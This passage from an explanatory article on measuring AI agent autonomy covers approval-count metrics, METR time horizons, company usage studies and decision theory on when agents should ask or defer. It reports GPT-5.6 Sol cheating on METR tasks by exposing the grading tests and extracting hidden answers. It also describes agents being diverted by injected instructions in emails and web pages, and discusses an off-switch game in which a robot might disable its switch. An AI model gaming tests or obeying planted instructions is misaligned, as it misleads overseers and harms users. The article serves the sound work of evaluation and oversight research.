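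A simple fix would be to test the agent exactly as it ships, let the standby user respond only when the agent contacts her, and record requests and successes separately. Few existing tests do anything like this. In *Measuring Data Science Automation*, Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025) surveyed evaluations of AI systems that analyse data. Most either had a model carry out steps set by a person or left an agent entirely alone. A few used simulated users, but collaboration between these two extremes was largely untested. Testini and colleagues argue that an evaluation should consider both the quality of the result and the human labour that went into it.

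### Counting approvals

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) focus on security and measure one part of the human labour that agents require. An agent that reads emails and web pages may come across text planted by an attacker, such as an instruction to forward the user's files, and may obey it. Many products guard against this attack, called an indirect prompt injection, by asking the user to approve every action with consequences, which takes up the user's time. Kolluri and colleagues wanted to measure how much of that time a better defence could save.

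Information-flow control is a defence that labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. The user's request is trusted, an email from a stranger is untrusted, and anything the agent derives from untrusted data is also untrusted. Before each tool call, the system checks the labels against a fixed rule. If the agent decided on the call without exposure to untrusted data, the call goes ahead. If the call breaks the rule, the agent has to ask a person.

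For each task *i* out of *n*, let *v*(*i*) be the number of tool calls in the agent's run that need a person's approval. The two measures are:

HITL load = the sum of *v*(*i*) over the tasks the agent completes

TCR@k = (the number of tasks the agent completes with *v*(*i*) ≤ *k*) ÷ *n*

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes with no approvals. TCR@∞ allows any number of approvals, so it is the ordinary benchmark success rate.

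Two hypothetical agents each attempt the same five tasks. Agent A completes four, with 0, 0, 1 and 3 approvals, and fails the fifth. Agent B completes three with no approvals and fails the other two.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| TCR@0 | 40% | 60% |
| TCR@1 | 60% | 60% |
| TCR@3 | 80% | 60% |
| HITL load | 4 | 0 |

Agent B has a perfect load of zero but completes fewer tasks, and an agent that failed every task would also have a load of zero. Dividing the load by the number of completed tasks doesn't help, because Agent A would then have one approval per completed task and Agent B would still have none. TCR@k is more informative because its denominator includes failed tasks. Agent B is the better choice if nobody will be available to approve anything, and Agent A is better if the user can spare three approvals per task. The gap between an agent's TCR@0 and its TCR@∞ also shows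 how much of its success depends on a person. This gap is 40 percentage points for Agent A and zero for Agent B.

Kolluri and colleagues compared four designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated jobs in banking, messaging, travel and office work. The basic agent asks for approval of every consequential action. "Basic-IFC" is the same agent with information-flow control, so it asks only when an action breaks the rule. FIDES, an existing system, also hides untrusted text from the model that does the planning unless that model chooses to look. PRUDENTIA, their own design, is built on FIDES. It tells the planning model what the rules are, so that the model can look for a route that won't require approval, and it can ask the user to vouch for a piece of data once instead of approving each action that follows from it. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini model, averaged over five repetitions:

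| Design | HITL load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic-IFC | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

The step from Basic to Basic-IFC is the most instructive for measuring autonomy. Only the rule for involving a person changed, and the load fell by a third while the task completion rate stayed the same. The assisted evaluation could easily miss this difference, since neither agent became better at the work. The result also supports Anthropic's view that autonomy belongs to the whole deployment and not just to the model.

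With a newer model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA's load was 19.2 and FIDES's was 36.8, but PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). This is a smaller version of the problem with Agent B, because the tasks that PRUDENTIA failed aren't counted in its load. The difference of 2.5 percentage points is probably too small to explain a load about half the size, unless the missing tasks each needed many approvals.

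The measures also correct an unfair comparison in earlier studies, which found that defences of this kind reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues point out that those studies allowed the protected agents no approvals (TCR@0) but in effect allowed the unprotected agents unlimited approvals (TCR@∞). If the user of an unprotected agent has to check every consequential action, the comparison should include the time she spends doing so.

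The second benchmark, WASP, has agents post a comment or upvote a post on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit, where attackers have planted instructions. The basic agent needed an average of about three approvals per task on GitLab and between one and two on Reddit, depending on the model. Attackers diverted it in 15% to 29% of GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of Reddit cases. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals, and no attack on it succeeded. It also completed more tasks in seven of the eight comparisons and the same number in the other, apparently because the planted instructions often confused the basic agent.

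PRUDENTIA's load of zero came on tasks that were about as favourable as possible. An agent can upvote a post without reading it, so PRUDENTIA never had to look at any untrusted text. The basic agent's load was high partly because the rules treated every click and keystroke as consequential. If they had required approval only for the final "submit", the same behaviour would have produced a much lower load. Loads from two studies are therefore comparable only if both count the same actions. The models are also old now, so these results are better evidence about the measures than about how autonomous current agents are.

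No person approved anything in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that broke the rule and assumed that a person would have approved all of them in successful runs. They left out failed runs because they thought a user would refuse some requests and give up. In most failed runs, the agent kept attempting actions that the rule blocked, which they expect a person would soon have noticed.

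The assumption is reasonable for comparing designs under identical conditions, but it makes both measures too optimistic as forecasts of what users will experience. A real user sometimes refuses a legitimate request or is asleep when it arrives, so a task that counts as completed in the test would fail. Users also spend time on runs that fail. If Agent A asked for nine approvals before failing its fifth task, its user may have answered as many as 13 requests, while its load is still 4. The count also doesn't reflect whether each question was worth asking, which a separate score, Ask-F1, attempts to measure.

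Kolluri and colleagues also acknowledge that passing the rule shows only that an attacker did not cause the action. The action may still be wrong, because the model may have misunderstood the request or invented a fact. They therefore say that information-flow control can replace human approval only when the approval is for security. An agent with a TCR@0 of 59% on AgentDojo completes 59% of the tasks without a security approval, but its user may want to be asked for other reasons.

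Even so, these two measures come closest to measuring autonomy as independence from people, because they count people's involvement and report success alongside it. Tests with real users could also count other kinds of involvement, such as corrections or takeovers.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do alone. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then had AI models attempt them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The original tasks came from software and research, and according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), they took people between one second and 16 hours.

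To find the 50% point, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, which amounts to:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The paper, originally titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the 80% horizons at roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks.

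METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its estimates, states that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that a horizon of ten hours does not mean the agent can work for ten hours without supervision. The agent may spend much more or much less time on the task. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace at a 50% success rate. Measuring how long agents actually run by themselves requires records of everyday use.

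Another reason the horizon measures capability rather than autonomy is that no model gets human help during the test, so only ability varies between models. Adding approval checkpoints to a product would lower its autonomy but leave the model's horizon unchanged. A developer can use the horizon to judge how much autonomy an agent could handle, though a 50% success rate is a low bar for letting an agent work unsupervised on a customer database.

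The human times used to calculate the horizon are approximate. METR gives its human testers the same instructions as the agents, so the testers know less about the task than a professional who does similar work every day, and they probably take longer. For some tasks METR has no reliable timing and uses an expert's estimate.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) revised its task set in *Time Horizon 1.1*, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, complains that 14 prompts dominated the discussion of AI in 2025 and suggests that the horizon may add little to a plain accuracy score.

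*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. It used results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and fitted the relationship without assuming a straight line. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose in close to a straight line elsewhere. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 minutes has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold.

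By mid-2026 the best models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different figures, depending on how METR treated cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
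|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. It thinks the wording of the instructions may affect how often models cheat.

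Cheating makes such a difference because the horizon of a strong model depends on a handful of long tasks. If a model passes most of those, the curve has hardly started to fall by the end of the task set, and METR has to extrapolate to find where it would cross 50%. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data at all for several of the most informative long tasks, hence an interval that runs up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and from the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

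METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present the new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), and write in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Models did worse on the judgement tasks than on coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

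These results fit Naam's complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks which a computer can mark, and so overstate the length of real work that agents can finish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives this some support. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their success rate was therefore below 50% on tasks much shorter than METR's 11 or 16 hours, though OpenAI used different tasks and its own methods. Like the time horizon, these estimates measure what agents could do without help, not how often OpenAI's researchers chose to step in.

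## How much do agents act alone in everyday use?

Only records of real work can show how often people step in, and most of those records belong to the companies that sell agents. One of the fullest analyses, published in February 2026 and covering late 2025 and early 2026, is the study in which Anthropic defined autonomy as a property of a whole deployment. Later figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that people now give agents much larger jobs, so the study is a better guide to how people supervise agents than to how autonomously agents work today.

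### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic had two sources. The first was Claude Code, its own coding agent, which supplied complete sessions, so Anthropic could time each stretch of work and see who ended it. But Claude Code is a single product, used overwhelmingly for programming. The second was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. This sample covered the agents of thousands of customers, but Anthropic has no reliable way to link one API request to the next, so it had to judge each tool call alone. The sample also over-represents agents that take many steps, since a job with two hundred tool calls counts two hundred times as much as a job with one.

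For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers couldn't inspect the underlying records, so Claude classified them instead. For each API tool call, Claude read the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, then estimated how complex the goal was, whether a person was taking part and whether the agent had any safeguards. It could also answer "not inferable". Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could. However, an API request may not show that an employee reviews the agent's emails in another program before they go out, and a cryptocurrency trade looks the same whether it is real or part of a test.

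### Longer runs and looser supervision

A turn in Claude Code starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months; only the very longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work.

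More experienced users let the agent act without approval more often, but they also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and the figure was over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that users who approve every step can refuse a bad one in advance and rarely need to interrupt, whereas users who have turned approvals off interrupt when something goes wrong.

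This is plausible, but people with 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. They were heavy users, averaging about five or more sessions a day, since the approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and the study came out five months later. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway. The 9% interruption rate doesn't measure how often people were watching without interrupting.

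By Claude's assessment, a person was involved in 87% of API tool calls for the simplest goals, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This is probably partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

### Who stops the work, and why

Claude also sorted 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code by reason. These were common reasons on each side:

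| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
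| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The interruption rate doesn't measure how often agents make mistakes, because at least 14% of interruptions came from users who had what they needed or wanted to do the next part themselves. Similarly, stopping for lack of a password doesn't show that an agent has good judgement, since it may be unable to continue.

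On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. The company adds that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often the agent asks.

About 80% of the API tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. In 73%, a person appeared to be in the loop in some way, though not necessarily by approving the action. About 0.8% of actions, or 8,000 tool calls in the sample, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

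The 73% is also an upper limit. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, the tool calls Claude had labeled as having no human involvement were nearly always labeled correctly, but some of those it had labeled as having human involvement had none. For example, an agent that moderates a website handles messages written by people, but those people aren't directing it. So probably about a quarter or more of the tool calls had no visible human involvement, although somebody may have reviewed the results later.

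### Could agents handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. As part of its argument, it compares two figures. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, and the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code ran for about 42 minutes. If an agent can do five hours' worth of a programmer's work in 42 minutes, there may be no gap at all. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures aren't directly comparable, but still says that together they suggest autonomy in practice lags behind what models can handle.

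Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also blurs this distinction when it describes Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as how long the model "could work".

Running time can also change when autonomy doesn't. Anthropic offers a fast mode that lets one of its models generate output 2.5 times as quickly. If generating output took up all of a 45-minute turn, the fast mode would cut the turn to 18 minutes, with the user no more involved than before.

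Anthropic's argument from the smooth growth of the longest turns isn't conclusive either. Users need time to discover what a new model can do, so better models could produce a gradual rise instead of jumps. The product's user base was also changing rapidly, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

The records of Anthropic's staff are more informative because they include success rates. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models could explain both changes, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections. The figures are evidence that autonomy rose with capability, but they don't show that it lagged behind capability.

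Most turns may be short because most requests are small. Somebody who asks for a one-line change and gets it in under a minute isn't limiting the agent's autonomy. Some of new users' apparent caution also reflects Claude Code's default settings, which Anthropic chose. Because Claude overestimated human involvement on the API, agents there probably acted alone more often than the headline figure implies, which would make any overhang smaller.

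Anthropic could test whether the overhang exists by asking users to leave the agent alone on a random selection of jobs and comparing the results with jobs where they intervened as usual. If the results were equally good, people would be stepping in more than they need to. Without such a test, the overhang is a reasonable guess by a company that studied its own product and would benefit if customers agreed.

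### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examined who makes the decisions in Claude Code, using about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

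Each user prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. There were about eight actions per prompt when users kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude controlled the planning. The agent took about 12 actions per prompt for experts in the subject and five for novices, which fits the idea that knowledgeable users can give instructions that let the agent do more before the next prompt. However, the classifier rated expertise partly by how precisely users gave directions, so detailed instructions may explain part of the difference.

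These counts leave out non-interactive use, in which a program rather than a person starts the agent. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. It probably also has the least human involvement, so the published figures could leave out much of the most autonomous work.

### Bigger jobs and several agents at once

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied how use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, changed up to June 2026. All the researchers had OpenAI affiliations, and two were paid contractors. They had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of people with individual accounts who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. For requests of an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to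 70.2%.

The estimates come from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. They measure the work people requested, whether or not the agent completed it. Users still gave further instructions after their first request. The first turn of a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to contain over an hour's worth of work, which suggests that people hand over most of a job at the start and then refine it.

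Time spent running agents varied widely, even within OpenAI. On 11 June 2026, the median employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently been running about 71 hours of agent work a day, with simultaneous agents counted separately. That is equivalent to about three agents working around the clock, or nine working an eight-hour day, and nobody could follow every step of either. Johnston and colleagues excluded gaps of more than 30 minutes, which usually meant that the agent was waiting for someone. Shorter waits may still count as running time, so 71 hours could overstate how much the agents did alone. The researchers also excluded turns run from batch scripts, which removes some of the use with the least human involvement.

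OpenAI's employees are not representative of other users. In one week in June, 28.6% of them had five or more agents running at once at some point, and only 10.7% never ran more than one at a time. About two thirds of Codex users outside the company never ran two at once. Most customers active on ChatGPT or Codex had not used Codex in the previous 28 days. Fewer than 1% of those with individual accounts had, compared with 17.3% of those with business accounts.

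A person who runs several agents has to divide their attention among them, so supervision changes even if no setting does. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites an internal Anthropic study describing employees who managed competing requests from agents and developed tools to triage them. Users can also do some of their steering in advance, which a count of interventions during the job would miss. For example, Codex "skills" are reusable instructions for a recurring kind of work, and the share of active users who invoked at least one each week rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June.

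### Agents that businesses build

Businesses that build their own agents often keep them under tight control. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and analysed the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

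Interviews with 20 teams help explain these limits. Sixteen had set the order of tasks in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It does each part alone but can't change the order. Another investigates faults in software but can only read the live system and write a report for an engineer. Just one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sealed-off environment with rigorous checks.

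The teams said they gave up some capability for reliability. Several described errors that became more common as tasks grew more complex, or said they relied on expert review because they had no adequate tests. This counts against a simple version of the overhang argument, because these developers were cautious in response to failures they had seen or couldn't rule out, not out of habit or unfamiliarity.

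The survey ran from July to October 2025 and drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues say their results shouldn't serve as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Their ten-step figure is also hard to compare with Claude Code's average of ten actions per prompt. Developers often impose step limits, while the Claude Code figure is an average of what happened. One system's "step" may also include several of another's actions.

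### How often people step in at OpenAI

People often intervene in long tasks, even at a company that uses agents heavily. In September 2026, OpenAI reported on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People had intervened at least once in more than half of those that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

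OpenAI concludes that agents still require significant human steering. The figure shows that people steered the agents, but not that the work would have failed without this steering. Some people may have intervened to change the requirements, as some Claude Code users did. The figure also means that up to half of these successful tasks may have had no intervention, which would be considerable independence for work that takes a person most of a day.

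By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. People set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. People and agents divide the work in much the same way in Claude Code.

### How much of its research Anthropic says Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its models carry out. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most for the results:

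- AL0: no AI involvement.
- AL3, "collaborates": AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI works without a human in the loop. It would find a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

In August 2026, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3. Anthropic found no area at AL5. AL4 includes a human supervisor by definition, although Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "drives" more than a quarter of the work.

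Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages and other documents. In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it notes that its own models made the ratings. So the models were judging how much of the company's research they lead, much as Claude had judged its own tool calls in February. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key metrics.

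Even if the ratings are accurate, the index doesn't measure independence from people. The definitions of AL3 and AL4 describe what AI can do, so they mix capability with autonomy. AL4 also covers very different kinds of supervision. A researcher who checks every change and one who reads the result the next morning could both be supervising work that Claude "leads".

Anthropic also disclosed how it monitors its agents. In August, about 30,000 were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, went to people. The automated checks don't reduce the agents' autonomy as defined here, even if they make the agents safer, because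 only human involvement does that. The employees who gave the agents their work may have stepped in much more often, but the monitoring figures don't include this.

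## When should an agent act, ask or stop?

The number of times people step in doesn't show how often they should. Under a general rule from decision theory, an agent should ask a person when the reply is likely to improve the outcome enough to justify the interruption. Applying this rule requires estimates of how likely the agent is to be right, how much harm an error would do and how valuable the person's attention is. The calculation is simple, but errors in those estimates can make the result wrong.

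### Two thresholds

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out when LookOut, an experimental assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program, should act, ask or hold back. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then open her calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

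Leaving the question aside at first, there are four possible outcomes, since the user either wants the help or doesn't, and LookOut either acts or doesn't. Acting is better than doing nothing once the probability that she wants the help passes a threshold, *p*\*. Setting the two expected values equal gives:

*p*\* = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Here "harm" is how much worse acting is than doing nothing when the user doesn't want help, and "benefit" is how much better acting is when she does.

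Asking is a compromise between acting and doing nothing. A needless question usually annoys the user less than a needless appointment, but if she wants the appointment, the question only delays it. Asking is therefore best when the probability that she wants it is neither high nor low. There are now two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting.

Both thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted window does more harm, so the threshold for opening one should be higher. If she is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, and the threshold falls. LookOut could also do less when its confidence was low. For example, if it couldn't find a date in the message, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to her, which is often better than a wrong guess or a question.

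### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A right action is worth 10 to the user, a wrong one costs her 90, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking costs 2 in time and attention. The person who answers is a perfect reviewer, who approves every right action and refuses every wrong one. If *p* is the probability that the action is right, the expected values are:

Act: 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*)

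Ask: 10*p* − 2

Do nothing: 0

The agent should do nothing when *p* is below 20%, because asking is better than doing nothing only when 10*p* is more than 2. It should act when *p* is above about 97.8%, because acting is better than asking only when 90(1 − *p*) is less than 2. Between those values, it should ask.

The second comparison implies that, with a perfect reviewer, an agent should act without asking when the chance of an error times its harm is less than the burden of asking. The value of a right action doesn't affect this choice, because the user gets that value either way. It matters only at the lower threshold, where the agent decides whether to raise the matter at all. The rule also assumes that the burden of asking is no more than 9. Above that, asking is never worthwhile, and the agent should act if the chance of being right is above 90% and otherwise do nothing.

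If the reviewer still approves every right action but catches only half of the wrong ones, asking is worth 10*p* − 45(1 − *p*) − 2, and the range of *p* in which the agent should ask shrinks to about 85.5% to 95.6%.

| Chance of being right | Act | Ask a perfect reviewer | Ask one who catches half | Best choice, perfect reviewer | Best choice, weaker reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −80 | −1 | −41.5 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
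| 50% | −40 | 3 | −19.5 | Ask | Do nothing |
| 90% | 0 | 7 | 2.5 | Ask | Ask |
| 97% | 7 | 7.7 | 6.35 | Ask | Act |
| 99% | 9 | 7.9 | 7.45 | Act | Act |

The agent should act alone more often if the reviewer is weak, because the only advantage of asking is that the reviewer stops some errors. If she stops half as many for the same cost, the chance of an error has to be twice as high (4.4% instead of 2.2%) before asking is worth it.

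The agent should also do nothing more often when the reviewer is imperfect. Doing nothing can't hurt the user in this example. If the reviewer is perfect, a bad proposal wastes only 2, because it goes no further. But if the reviewer misses half the errors, half of the bad proposals go ahead, and each one loses the user 90. An agent that is 50% sure its proposal is good would then lose 19.5 on average by asking, so it should drop the idea.

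If the reviewer catches fewer than about 22% of errors, the agent should not ask at any level of confidence. Requiring approval can still look prudent in that case, so experiments on how many errors real reviewers catch are important.

Not everyone will accept a rule based on average losses. If an agent takes fifty actions and is 98% sure of each, it can expect one error, a loss of 90. Asking a perfect reviewer all fifty times would mean a loss of 100, so under the rule the agent should act every time and accept the error. This is sensible for small losses that recur, but a company that could not survive one such error should set its harm much higher than 90.

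### Answers and corrections

In the example, the person can only say yes or no, but people can often supply the right answer too. When the booking-site agent asks whether dates put the day or the month first, the programmer tells it which. Asking is then worth 10 − 2 = 8 however unsure the agent is, so it should ask whenever it is less than 98% sure and never needs to give up. Even an agent that is only 10% sure should ask, although it should stop without asking if the person can only say yes or no.

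In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for deciding when an agent built on a language model should ask the user a question and when it should act. The model lists what the user might want and assigns each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it generates possible answers, updates the probabilities for each answer, and calculates how much the question would improve its final choice on average. This improvement is the question's value of information. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the user's effort in answering, and acts once no question's value exceeds that effort.

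The common alternative is for the agent to ask whenever the model's confidence is below a fixed level. Dong and colleagues object that this ignores what is at stake. An agent that is 90% sure may reasonably guess an animal in a parlour game but shouldn't guess a diagnosis. They compared the two methods on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, and theirs matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The stakes in the guessing and diagnosis tasks were rewards for a correct answer (1 for an animal and 10 for a disease), which is a milder test than one where a wrong action does damage. Their method also looks only one question ahead, so it could miss two questions that are useful only together.

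Sometimes the user can correct an agent's action afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) accounts for this possibility, which it says earlier work on clarifying questions neglected. Its assistant compares the expected benefit of asking first with that of acting and being corrected. In a question-answering task modified to allow corrections, the assistant often calculated that asking first would bring no extra benefit.

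In the invented example, suppose the programmer can undo and redo a wrong edit for a total loss of 4. Acting is then worth 10 − 4(1 − *p*) and is better than asking when the agent is more than 50% sure, compared with 98% when an error meant a loss of 90. The lower threshold applies only if she notices the error and can reverse it, and an agent can't rely on either when it emails a customer.

### When review is free and perfect

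*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts with a reviewer who makes no mistakes, and consulting her has no downside. A robot can act without consulting her, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. The action is worth *U* to her. She knows *U*, but the robot doesn't, though it aims to do what is best for her. If it waits, she lets it go ahead when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative.

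Waiting is therefore worth the average of *U* with all the negative cases replaced by zero. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between this and its best alternative:

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to *U* being above zero and some to it being below. In the worked example, *U* is 10 with probability *p* and −90 otherwise, so Δ is the smaller of 10*p* and 90(1 − *p*). It is 9 when *p* is 90%, 0.9 when *p* is 99% and zero when *p* is 0% or 100%. Without the earlier penalty of 2 for asking, the robot should ask whenever *p* is between 0% and 100%, rather than only between 20% and 97.8%.

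The argument depends on the robot treating the person's decision about the off-switch as evidence of what they want. If the robot regards that decision as random, waiting for it never beats the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot has a reason not to disable its off-switch if it is unsure what people want and treats their decisions as evidence.

They then let the person make mistakes. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. In their model, the person errs more often when less is at stake. The robot should defer to her only if its uncertainty about *U* is large enough compared with her unreliability. If it is certain of *U*, it has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong.

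A reviewer who approves everything doesn't fit this model because all her errors are in one direction, but the formula still applies to her. Her approval carries no information, so waiting for it is worth exactly as much as acting. If waiting has any downside, acting is better. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. It calls the original paper's assumptions about the distributions of beliefs and errors typically unrealistic.

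Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Making an agent more uncertain than that strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

### When nobody answers

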